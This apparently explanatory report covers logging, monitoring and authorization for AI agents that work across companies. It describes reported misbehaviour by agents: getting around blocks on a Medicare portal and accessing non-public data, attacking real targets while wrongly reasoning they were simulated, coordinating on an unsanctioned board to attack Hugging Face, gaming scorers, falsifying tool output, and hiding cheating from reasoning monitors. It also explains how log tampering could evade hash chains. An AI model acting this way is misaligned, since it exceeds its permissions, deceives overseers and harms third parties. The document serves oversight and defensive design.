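An investigator can follow the parent IDs from the reading of the correction back to the orchestrator. When a call goes to another company's service, the caller sends the trace ID and its own span ID in a request header so that the service can record its work under the same trace. But anyone can copy these IDs, so they don't prove that the orchestrator delegated anything. The `chain` field should come from a credential that the enforcement point has verified.

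Parent IDs also don't show which data influenced a call. The email to Ben may contain what the checker read, but it is not a descendant of the checker's read. The `inputs` fields record these links, much as FORGE's event graph does. The email's record lists the checker's report as an input, and the report's record lists the correction.

A company shouldn't rely on these traces as its only audit log. The conventions leave out a tool's arguments and results unless the developer includes them, and the company would have to add its own fields for the policy version, decision and approval. Many tracing systems also save money by keeping only a sample of traces, which is enough to find slow software but could miss the call that leaked a file. It is safer to write a separate audit record for every call and include the trace ID, as in the example. Some fields in the conventions have been renamed,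 so the company should also record which version it used.

### Hash-chained logs

Someone who has misused an agent may try to edit the log. Muruaga's monitor makes most edits detectable with SHA-256, a function that turns any data into a short code called a hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash.

Each entry in the log contains the hash of the entry before it. With H for the hash function and rᵢ for the content of the i-th record, the entries are:

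- e₁ = (r₁, a fixed starting value)
- e₂ = (r₂, H(e₁))
- e₃ = (r₃, H(e₂))

Suppose an administrator changes r₂ to hide who approved a call:

1. The altered e₂ has a new hash.
2. Entry e₃ still contains the old hash, so anyone who recomputes the chain finds a mismatch between the two.
3. To remove the mismatch, the administrator has to replace the hash in e₃. That changes e₃'s own hash, so e₄ needs a correction as well, and so on to the end of the log.

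Deleting an entry from the middle causes the same mismatch, but deleting entries from the end does not. If somebody removes the last three entries from a 100-entry log, entry 97 still contains the correct hash of entry 96, and no remaining entry refers to the missing ones. This gap is serious because a person who has just misused an agent would want to remove the latest entries. Computing a hash also requires no secret key, so an administrator who can rewrite the rest of the log can continue step 3 through the last entry and leave no mismatch.

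Muruaga recommends regularly publishing the latest hash somewhere independent and using storage that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. Ana's company could send the hash to its auditors every ten minutes. If its agents make two calls a second, somebody who gets around the storage rules could still remove up to 1,200 recent records before the next hash goes out. The chain also preserves only what the enforcement point wrote, including any mistakes, such as recording the wrong user.

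### No record, no call

Muruaga's monitor blocks a tool call if it can't reach the store that holds the log. Without this rule, an attacker could disable logging and then act unobserved.

A store may respond to the monitor and still fail to save a record, for instance because its disk is full. The enforcement point should wait for the store to confirm that it has saved the record before releasing the call. It can't log the result before the call takes effect, because there is no result to record until, for example, an email has been sent. But it can block the agent's next call until the result is in the log.

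The drawback is that every agent stops if the log fails. Ana can probably wait an hour for her summary, but a hospital that uses agents to order supplies may not be able to wait. A backup store in another location makes a stoppage less likely. Exempting calls that only read data would reduce the disruption, but a read can itself be misuse, as when an agent opens payroll files for the wrong person.

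### What to keep in the log

A complete record of Ana's session would contain confidential figures, her colleagues' names and the instruction hidden in the invoice. The log would duplicate data from the finance database, and engineers who can't open the database can often read the logs.

One remedy is to store a hash in place of the content, as the `result_digest` field does. An investigator with a leaked file can then check whether it matches what the agent received. But a plain hash protects short values badly. If a salary is a whole number of euros between 20,000 and 200,000, an ordinary computer can hash all 180,001 possibilities almost instantly and see which one matches. The software can prevent this by adding a long, secret random value to the salary before hashing it.

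Hashes are also of little use when nobody still has the original. If the provider has overwritten the correction, the company can't work out from the hash what the checker read, which it may need to know to warn the people affected.

It therefore makes sense to keep the full content in a separate encrypted store and put only the protected hash in the chain. When somebody has a legal right to have their data erased, or the retention period ends, the company deletes the content and the random value but leaves the hash, so the chain remains intact. Reading the content store should require its own approval, and the company could keep the content of outside emails and refused calls longer than that of routine reads.

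### The EU's record-keeping rules

The EU AI Act sets minimum logging requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it once it is in use. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and the organisation that uses it to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

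The EU AI Act doesn't specify individual log fields for most systems, so a log could comply without recording a delegation chain or a policy version. The main exception is remote biometric identification, for which Article 12 lists what the log must contain.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

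Ana's orchestrator probably isn't high-risk, because summarising accounts is not a listed use. That would change if the company had the same agents screen job applicants or evaluate its staff.

### Ways to look for misuse

Logs help detect misuse only if somebody examines them, and Ana's company might produce thousands of records a day. Searching them with fixed rules takes the fewest resources. The company could raise an alert whenever an agent emails an outside address within an hour of opening payroll data, or whenever a call succeeds after several refusals. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Australia's Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, describes an agent that was repeatedly blocked on a government website and found a way around the blocks. A rule about refusals would also flag many agents doing legitimate work, since a refused agent often corrects its call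 and finishes the task properly.

Software can also compare each agent with its own past behaviour. If the checker normally opens ten files and one day opens 400, that deserves attention even though nobody wrote a rule about it. But legitimate activity at the end of a financial year can look abnormal too, and a newly defined sub-agent has no history to compare with.

A language model can read a whole session and judge whether the actions fit the task. *Async Control* (Stickland, Michelfeit and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of review at the UK government's AI Security Institute. One team designed coding agents that sabotaged their work, and another built monitors that examined the agents' actions afterwards. In a simulated workplace held back for testing, the best combination of monitors caught 94% of the sabotage with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The result is encouraging, but the sabotage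 was artificial, and another team of attackers might have hidden it better.

The monitor's accuracy also depends on what it can read. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) studied an OpenAI model that cheated on programming tasks during training. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, while one that saw only its actions caught 60%. When the researchers penalised the model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning.

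Written reasoning can mislead a monitor even without such training. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined an Anthropic model that had targeted real people during a cyber test. In simulated repeats of the test, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder. A reviewer should therefore give more weight to what the agent did than to its explanation. Anthropic's auto mode withholds the agent's explanations from its classifier for the same reason.

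Reviewers who check a random sample of calls are unlikely to find rare misuse. If ten calls in a million are misuse, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including one. Reviewers also learn little about what a detector missed by sampling the calls it passed. Even if they find 1,000 of those calls harmless, the rate of misuse among passed calls could plausibly be as high as 3,000 in a million.

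Human reviewers are more useful when they see only the cases that software has already flagged. In *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents* (2025), Kale, Zhang and colleagues found that this raised recall, the share of misuse detected, by about 15% at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

### Ten bad calls in a million

A detector can have good error rates and still produce mostly false alerts. Suppose the company's agents make a million calls, of which ten are misuse, and the detector has 90% recall and a false-alarm rate of 1%:

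- It catches 0.90 × 10 = 9 of the bad calls.
- It wrongly flags 0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000 harmless ones.

Only 9 of about 10,009 alerts are true. At two minutes per alert, one person would need more than eight working weeks to review them all and would probably stop reading carefully long before the end.

In general, if p is the share of calls that are misuse, R the recall and F the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are true is:

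pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

When misuse is this rare, the false-alarm rate matters far more than recall. Raising recall from 90% to 100% would add one true alert without removing any false ones. For half the alerts to be true at 90% recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%, or nine false alarms in the million.

Published detectors fall far short of that. At the error rates Anthropic reported for auto mode's full classifier, this company would catch about eight of the ten bad calls and get about 4,000 false alerts. At AEGIS's false-alarm rate, it would get about 12,000.

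The company can reduce the number of alerts by reviewing whole sessions instead of single calls. If an average session has 50 calls, a million calls make 20,000 sessions, and a false-alarm rate of 1% per session produces about 200 false alerts. A monitor also has more evidence when it reads the full session.

A second detector could check the first one's alerts. With the same error rates, it would leave about 8 true alerts and 100 false ones if the two detectors made mistakes independently. Often they won't, because both are likely to flag an unusual but harmless call, such as an auditor's request for every invoice of the year.

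Blocking some misuse in advance also leaves less for the detector to find. If a fixed rule blocks all email to unknown outside addresses, nobody has to search a million records for messages to the supplier.

### One hour after three days

Two incidents from the summer of 2026 show how long it can take to notice and respond to misuse by an agent. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the first, in which agents were trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI had deliberately given them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

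On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. They then searched the records of all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, spread across ten runs. AISI has found no resulting harm.

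The response came within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July, so some of them went unnoticed for up to three days. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project, and a volunteer maintainer spotted and rejected it. AISI acknowledges that real-time monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner, and is now adding it. It is also auditing earlier tests and, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, has scanned around 40,000 old transcripts.

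### Twelve weeks from access to notice

The second incident took far longer to come to light. In June, OpenAI was training and evaluating an internal model without the full safeguards of its public products. An agent running the model had been researching medical spending when it gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents tabled in parliament. The access took place on 18 June UTC, which was early on 19 June in Canberra.

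| Date in Canberra | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
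| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |

The first 54 days passed before OpenAI detected the incident. It did so only because its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July had prompted a review of earlier activity. That review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so even a very low false-alarm rate would have produced a huge number of alerts. The review also depended on old logs, and would have found no record of the incident if OpenAI had deleted them after 30 days.

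The next 29 days were a reporting delay that no detector could have shortened. The email then went to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises and accepts that it should have handled its response better. An OpenAI executive told Australian lawmakers much the same on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

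OpenAI's accounts of what the agent took also differ. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials. In its later statement, quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), it listed credentials among the things the agent retrieved. The agency would have to replace any exposed credentials, so it needs a reliable record of what each call returned. In both accounts, OpenAI said it had found no access to individual patients' records, and the government has described the portal as non-sensitive.

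When the incident happened, it was entirely up to OpenAI whether to disclose it. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that the Australian government has since accepted all the recommendations of a rapid review, including a requirement that AI companies report such incidents immediately. The government plans to legislate this requirement in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic have told parliament that they would welcome mandatory reporting. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* adds that companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties, although the deadline isn't yet clear.

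A reporting deadline that runs from the day a company discovers an incident would have shortened only the last 29 of the 83 days before OpenAI's email. It could even discourage companies from searching their logs, since they would not have to report incidents they hadn't found. The deadline therefore needs to be paired with a duty to monitor.

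## Policies for agents that call agents run by others

Suppose Ana's company hires an outside accounting firm to check the third-quarter figures independently, and the firm's own agent does the work. The orchestrator sends this agent the draft and a request, and receives a reply that the figures agree. Before replying, the firm's agent may have searched a database, started two sub-agents and sent part of the draft to a hosted model. None of those calls would have passed through an enforcement point that Ana's company controls.

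| What Ana's company can do | With its own checker | With the firm's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the agent's tools | Yes | No |
| Stop a single tool call | Yes | Only a call to the company's own services |
| Read the log of its calls | Yes | Only if the firm supplies it |
| Shut the agent down | Yes | No |
| Withdraw its access to the company's records | Yes | Yes, but the firm may keep copies |

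The company therefore needs some other reason to rely on the answer. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind say that a delegator hands over authority and responsibility as well as work, and that someone has to be accountable for the outcome. How much trust this takes depends partly on how easily the delegator can verify the result. Ana's company can check a total by adding it up again, whoever produced it, but it can't easily check the firm's judgement that a customer will probably repay a debt. Tomašev and colleagues also want stricter limits on actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email outside the company.

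*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings by the rules that the agents' operators share. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, called federated governance, several organisations accept a common set of rules. The report compares this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine despite involving two national regulators because both countries work within one international framework. In the third, an open environment, the operators share no rules. Ana's company and the accounting firm are in the second setting if their contract covers their agents. If the orchestrator had picked a checker from a public directory, Ana's company would be in the third setting, where the report advises assuming that any outside agent may be hostile.

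### When every access is allowed

Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, gives a formal description of the problem. A system has people, agents and data resources, and two functions:

- auth(s, r, t) returns "allow" or "deny" when principal s asks for resource r at time t.
- delegate(s₁, s₂, t) returns the permissions that s₁ passes to s₂ at time t.

One run of a workflow is a graph W = (V, E). Each point in V is an action by an agent, such as retrieving data or combining results, and each arrow in E shows data passing from one action to the next.

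Ordinary access control checks each retrieval separately. Tallam calls the task of keeping the whole graph within its authorised limits authorization propagation, and divides it into three problems. The first is deciding what permissions should result when authority is delegated along a chain. The second is deciding whether the person who asked may receive a result derived from several sources, given that they were allowed to access each one. The third is deciding which point in time to use when checking permissions for work that takes hours or days. All three problems can arise without an attacker, so solving prompt injection would not remove them.

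In Tallam's example, an analyst asks for a summary of liabilities that could change a company's valuation. The retrieval agent is allowed to open the main set of documents but not a restricted workspace, which contains a memo about a possible liability. Every access follows the rules, but the analyst could get a summary that looks complete and omits the memo. Similarly, Ana can't tell from "the figures agree" which records the firm's agent could open, just as she couldn't with the company's own checker.

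### Two policies that can't both be followed

Ana's company requires outside parties to delete its records once a check is finished. The accounting firm requires its agents to keep all their working papers, including source records, for seven years, so the firm's agent can't comply with both policies.

Taking the intersection of two policies, as Muruaga's monitor does with scopes, works for permissions. If either company forbids emails to third parties, the agent sends none. But these two policies also impose duties. Let P₁ and P₂ be the sets of actions that the two policies permit, and O₁ and O₂ the sets they require. The agent can comply with both only if:

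O₁ ∪ O₂ ⊆ P₁ ∩ P₂

The firm's policy requires the agent to keep the records and the company's policy forbids keeping them, so the condition fails. Denying every action by default doesn't help, because an agent that does nothing still has the records and so violates the company's policy.

The best available proposal is to settle such conflicts before the agents start work. Reid and colleagues recommend an agreement that sets standards of conduct for the agents, names an arbitrator, specifies what counts as evidence, and allows time to cancel valuable commitments. Without such an agreement, each company can claim that its agent acted correctly, and both may be right under their own rules. For the working papers, the agreement might let the firm keep its calculations but not the records behind them.

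The two companies still have to foresee a conflict for their agreement to settle it. Agents can reach an unforeseen conflict in seconds, while an arbitrator may need weeks to resolve it, so the safest default is to hold the work until people from both companies decide. The agreement also binds only those who signed it. If the firm's agent gets exchange rates from a third company's agent, that company has its own policy and may never have heard of Ana's.

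Ana's company also has no direct way to confirm that the firm deleted anything. Reid and colleagues suggest that each organisation sign the records of its own agents' actions and add them to a shared log that nobody can alter unnoticed. A shared identity system would let investigators combine both organisations' records. Signing a record commits the firm to its account of events but doesn't prove the account is true.

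### What "read customer records" means

Suppose the company gives the firm's agent permission to "read customer records". The company means that the agent may look up invoices for businesses the company sells to, and only for this one check. The firm's software copies every record it reads into a search index so its agents can reuse them. It also treats the people named on an invoice as customers and looks up their details. The agent has stayed within its permission as the firm understands it, and both companies' logs show an authorised read.

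Reid and colleagues call this semantic divergence, and give "deadline" and "authorised" as other terms that two companies may understand differently. It is hard to notice because nothing fails. Software can require all messages to use the same format, but the two sides can still give the same field different meanings.

A restriction can also disappear when software turns a policy into a credential. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user lets an agent send one summary to one person. The system records this correctly and then issues a credential that says only "send mail". The mail service can verify the credential, but it never receives the limits on content and recipient. Zhou and Zhang state the condition that a faithful translation has to meet:

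α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

Here P is the approved policy and M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. E(M(P)) is everything those credentials and checks allow to happen, α describes those effects in the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. For the accounting firm, an accurate α would describe each lookup as "read and store". The policy permits only reading, so the condition fails even though the credential is valid. If α leaves out the storing, the condition holds and the company never learns about the index.

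Zhou and Zhang therefore propose effect contracts, which list the resources that a tool operation may access, the data it may send and to whom, and the changes it may make elsewhere. Reid and colleagues add a shared vocabulary and a step in which both agents state the terms in a structured form before committing to anything. If these ideas were combined, the firm's agent could state that it will "read and store for seven years", and the company's policy engine could refuse the request before any record leaves the company.

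All of this depends on the firm describing its tools accurately and keeping the descriptions up to date. If a supplier changes one of those tools to forward data to another service, the tool's name and arguments may stay the same. Ana's company can't inspect the tool. It could take part in joint tests, which Reid and colleagues recommend, but a test can only reveal behaviour it triggers.

### Permitted answers and a forbidden conclusion

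To check the salary costs in the accounts, the firm's agent asks an outside payroll provider's agent for the finance department's monthly totals, which were €412,000 in August and €417,500 in September. It also asks the company's HR agent how the department's staff changed, and learns that one person joined at the start of September and nobody left. The firm's agent is allowed to receive both answers but not to see individual salaries. However, if nobody else's pay changed, it can subtract the August total from the September total and find that the new employee earns €5,500 a month.

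Tallam calls this aggregation inference. Statisticians and intelligence agencies knew about the problem long before there were AI agents, but agents make it harder to control. They may discover their sources as they work, and they combine the data using a neural network whose behaviour nobody has fully specified. The person who receives the result may not know what went into it. Tallam cites a test of attacks that split a legitimate request into subtasks that are each harmless but together break the security policy. The attacks succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios.

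A ban on combining payroll totals with staff changes would prevent the subtraction if one monitor recorded both answers, as Muruaga's monitor does within a session. But here the payroll provider has a record of one answer and the company has a record of the other. Only the firm, which the ban is meant to restrain, has both. Sending every answer to a shared monitor would make the ban enforceable, but it would also give the data to another party.

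Tallam proposes three partial measures: policies that limit which sources an agent may combine, a graph of the sources behind each result, and a way to inspect those sources afterwards. The agreement between the companies could require the firm to apply the first two before its agent reports to anyone. This would limit what the firm passes on, but not what its agent has already worked out.

The data's owners can also release less information. If the payroll provider rounded its totals to the nearest €10,000, the firm's agent would see €410,000 and €420,000 and could no longer calculate the exact salary. But it also couldn't check the accounts to the euro, as Ana wants. Reid and colleagues suggest replacing names with placeholders that separate software fills in only for authorised recipients. This hides who joined, but anyone in the department already knows that. Tallam regards the general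 problem as unsolved.

### Permission that changes while work continues

Reid and colleagues describe a company that lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. The agent negotiates with a seller's agent for several days, during which someone at the company realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. Because the purchasing agent read its limit only at the start, it agrees to a price above the new one. If both agents belonged to the same company, somebody could cancel the order, but here the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

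Tallam compares three times at which a system can check permission:

| Time of the check | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| When the work starts | Simple | Later restrictions have no effect |
| At each access to data | Uses current permissions | The work may fail halfway through |
| Before delivering the result | Can keep a forbidden result from the person who asked | The agents have already read the data, and the effort may be wasted |

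The purchase needed a check just before the agent committed the money. Reid and colleagues would also add a cooling-off period before a deal becomes final. For Ana's report, it makes sense to check at each access and again before delivery, since wasting an hour of computing does less harm than leaking a ledger.

Sometimes permission should change even though nobody has edited the rules, because an agent in the chain is no longer safe to trust. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, present a model for this case. It separates the most that an agent may do under its delegation, D, from what it may do at time t, E(t). In simplified notation:

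E(t) = D ∩ C(t) ∩ K(t)

C(t) contains the operations allowed on this branch of the workflow in its current mode, which may be normal, restricted or "jail". K(t) contains the operations the policy allows given the reported condition of the agent and the relevant agents above it in the chain. Since E(t) is an intersection, no report can give the agent an operation outside D.

Suppose authority passes from Ana to the orchestrator, then to the firm's agent, then to the firm's data agent, which may read and write a shared worksheet. Reports can affect the chain in both directions:

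- **From above.** If a security monitor reports that an attacker has taken over the orchestrator, the policy can stop the data agent from writing, although its credential is still valid.
- **From below.** If the data agent reads a document with hidden instructions, the policy can put the branch in jail mode. Its agents might then be able to read diagnostic files but not write, publish or delegate. The orchestrator's actions that depend on this branch need a fresh decision, while Ana's other tasks continue.
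- **No report.** If the policy requires a report on the orchestrator's condition and the latest one is missing or out of date, the system denies the write.

Khan and Syed derive five properties of the model, including that restricting one branch leaves unrelated branches alone. The arguments are sound but short, because most of the properties follow directly from the definitions. The paper has worked examples but no experiments. It also assumes a single trusted policy, trustworthy reports and an enforcement point in front of every protected tool, which two companies with separate systems don't have. A firm whose agent was compromised would have to tell its client promptly, which it may be reluctant to do, and the client would have to decide which reports to believe, since a false one could stop legitimate work.

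If the firm's agent doesn't answer in time, the orchestrator can't tell whether it did the work. Withdrawing permission prevents another attempt but doesn't show whether the first one succeeded. Services often recognise a repeated request by its identifier, but Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may respond to a timeout by rewording the request, splitting it or choosing another tool. The second attempt then no longer matches the first. Until the firm confirms the outcome, the company should assume that the work may have been done and the money spent.

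### Messages that influence without authority

Suppose the firm's agent replies that the figures agree and adds that Ana's finance director has approved sending the firm the full ledger. The orchestrator is allowed to email the firm. The reply contains no credentials and changes no permissions, but it may still lead the orchestrator to send the ledger.

Zhou and Zhang distinguish two uses of such a message. It can help an agent make a choice that its permission already covers, for instance by stating which of two approved files the firm still needs. The agent needs suitable evidence to make that choice. The message can also be a request for something the permission doesn't cover. That requires a decision from someone entitled to make it, so the company should ask the finance director instead of accepting the firm's account. Provenance rules like FORGE's can enforce part of this by tracing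 where a recipient or an approval came from.

Rules of this kind don't catch a request that is permitted but unwise. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of a "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations, meaning the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking. In current AI models, safety training and system instructions set its limits. A harmful request that stays within those limits can pass through many agents in a chain, with each acting as an "unthinking router". Tomašev and colleagues want agents to stop and question a request that looks odd in context, or to ask a person. This is sensible, but like Anthropic's auto mode it relies on a model's judgement, and people may stop reading the questions if there are too many.

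An attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows how agents can influence one another. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them isolated from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 went on to take part in the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They used the board to look for ways to fool the software that scored them, and this search led to the attack.

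No agent on the board had authority over the others, but many took orders. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced back to this coordinator. Some agents agreed to experiments that put their own tasks at risk, occasionally under pressure from "recruiters". Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined it. According to METR, the agents that joined recognised that the attack was outside their tasks and unethical, but thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers.

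These figures are approximate. METR used AI agents that it describes as often unreliable for much of the analysis, and its data was missing a small part of the communication. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential details from the report, though METR says it points out any important removals.

OpenAI ran all of these agents, so the case doesn't show one company's agent getting around another company's policy through delegated work. Hugging Face was the target and had never agreed to accept the agents' requests. The agents were also unusually alike. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity and identifies an unreleased internal model as the main one involved. Agents built on different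 models and run by competing companies might have been less likely to help each other.

The case does show that hundreds of agents can organise through messages that carry no authority, even when their operator intended them to have no contact. A rule that checks only credentials would not have flagged the messages themselves. The case also suggests that a similar incident between companies would be harder to investigate. OpenAI could give the investigators about 1,300 transcripts because the agents were its own. In at least 96 of them, agents had falsified the output of a tool call. These falsifications were small, obvious tests, but a company that received such a transcript from another operator might have no original to compare it with.

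There is less evidence from agents with many different owners. Reid and colleagues cite a study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents. The count is evidence that people or agents are trying this, but it doesn't measure how often they succeed.

### Seven requirements

Tallam derives seven requirements that any authorization system for such workflows should meet. Tallam matches Prakash's AIP tokens to R2 and partly to R5, and matches PCAS, a monitor with a dependency graph much like FORGE's, to R3 and R5. The other entries in the last column are inferred from Tallam's descriptions of each system.

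| Requirement | What it means for Ana's report | Closest existing mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| R1. Each agent has its own identity and limited permissions | The firm's agent doesn't use an account that the whole firm shares | OIDC-A, a proposed extension of a common login standard |
| R2. Delegation is explicit, limited and recorded | The orchestrator passes on only this check | AIP's tokens |
| R3. The system checks permission at every retrieval of data | The records service checks each lookup by the firm's agent | PCAS |
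| R4. Policies can limit combinations of sources | The firm can't combine payroll totals with staff changes | PCAS in part, by tracing the sources |
| R5. One record covers the whole workflow | An investigator can follow the check through both companies | AIP and PCAS, each in part |
| R6. The time of each check is a deliberate policy choice | Someone has decided whether to check before delivery | Credentials that expire after a set number of operations, in part |
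| R7. After a violation, the system can find every result that depended on it | If one record was off limits, the firm can list the reports that used it | None complete; a graph like PCAS's could help |

No single system meets all seven. Tallam suggests combining several, but considers it an open question whether this would create new failures. PCAS may come closest to covering the middle of the list. According to Tallam, it raised agents' compliance with policies from 48% to 93%. However, PCAS can trace only the events it records, and the firm's internal messages never reach a monitor at Ana's company.

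Tallam works for a software vendor, Kamiwaza AI. The direct evidence for the requirements comes from three faults in one company's platform. In one, a user's session failed to connect to a workspace, and the software silently gave the session wider access instead of refusing it. In another, the platform reported that a user had entered a restricted workspace when the restriction had never taken effect. In the third, the platform could verify the name of an add-on but not that its software was genuine. None of the faults involved an attacker. Three cases can't show that the list of requirements is complete, but these are ordinary mistakes that two companies could easily make when they connect their systems.

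### Gateways, tokens or contracts

Designers disagree about where to enforce policies when several operators are involved. One approach sends all traffic through a central gateway. The other has each service verify signed tokens itself and relies on contracts for anything the tokens can't express.

A gateway can enforce rules without any cooperation from the other side. The prototype by Millstone and colleagues almost eliminated security failures in its tests. Reid and colleagues suggest that a marketplace running a gateway for all its members could also do things that no single member can, such as enforcing a common message format, looking for suspicious patterns across many companies' agents, and pausing trading when it finds one.

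But a shared gateway gives its operator access to everybody's traffic, and if it fails, all the members stop working. Competing companies may not agree on who should run it. Tallam also argues that authorization can't be a gateway that agents pass through once, and compares it to encryption on the web. Websites used to encrypt only their sensitive pages, until encrypting everything proved less trouble than deciding each time and sometimes getting it wrong. Tallam likewise wants a check at every retrieval, delegation and combination of results. This is a good argument against a single check at the entrance, but a weaker one against a gateway like that of Millstone and colleagues, which checks every request and response. Even that gateway can't check what happens inside the accounting firm, though.

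Tokens don't need a central operator. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a credential that an agent's owner signs for that agent alone. In its example, Alice lets her agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times. A separate record names Alice as the agent's owner, so that someone is accountable for what it does. Any company's service can apply the limit if it can verify her signature.

A token can specify an exact amount and end time, but it doesn't define what "trade" includes or prevent the agent from combining two permitted answers. The health-insurance experiment by Donno and colleagues showed that services also have to check more than the signature.

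Contracts can cover what the caller can't observe, such as how long the other firm keeps records and which other companies may receive them. But enforcement is slow and mostly comes after the damage is done. Contracts also require a known partner who can be held to them, and the operator of an agent found in a public directory may not meet that requirement.

The strongest arrangement for Ana's company would use all three: a gateway in front of its own records to limit what leaves, a token to identify the firm's agent and this particular task, and a contract to govern what the firm does with the data. The gateway deserves the most effort because it is the only one that still works if the firm is careless or dishonest. If the firm won't agree to suitable terms, the company can send it less data or keep the check in-house. Tomašev and colleagues note that monitoring and assurance for high-stakes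 work can cost so much that a human may be cheaper.
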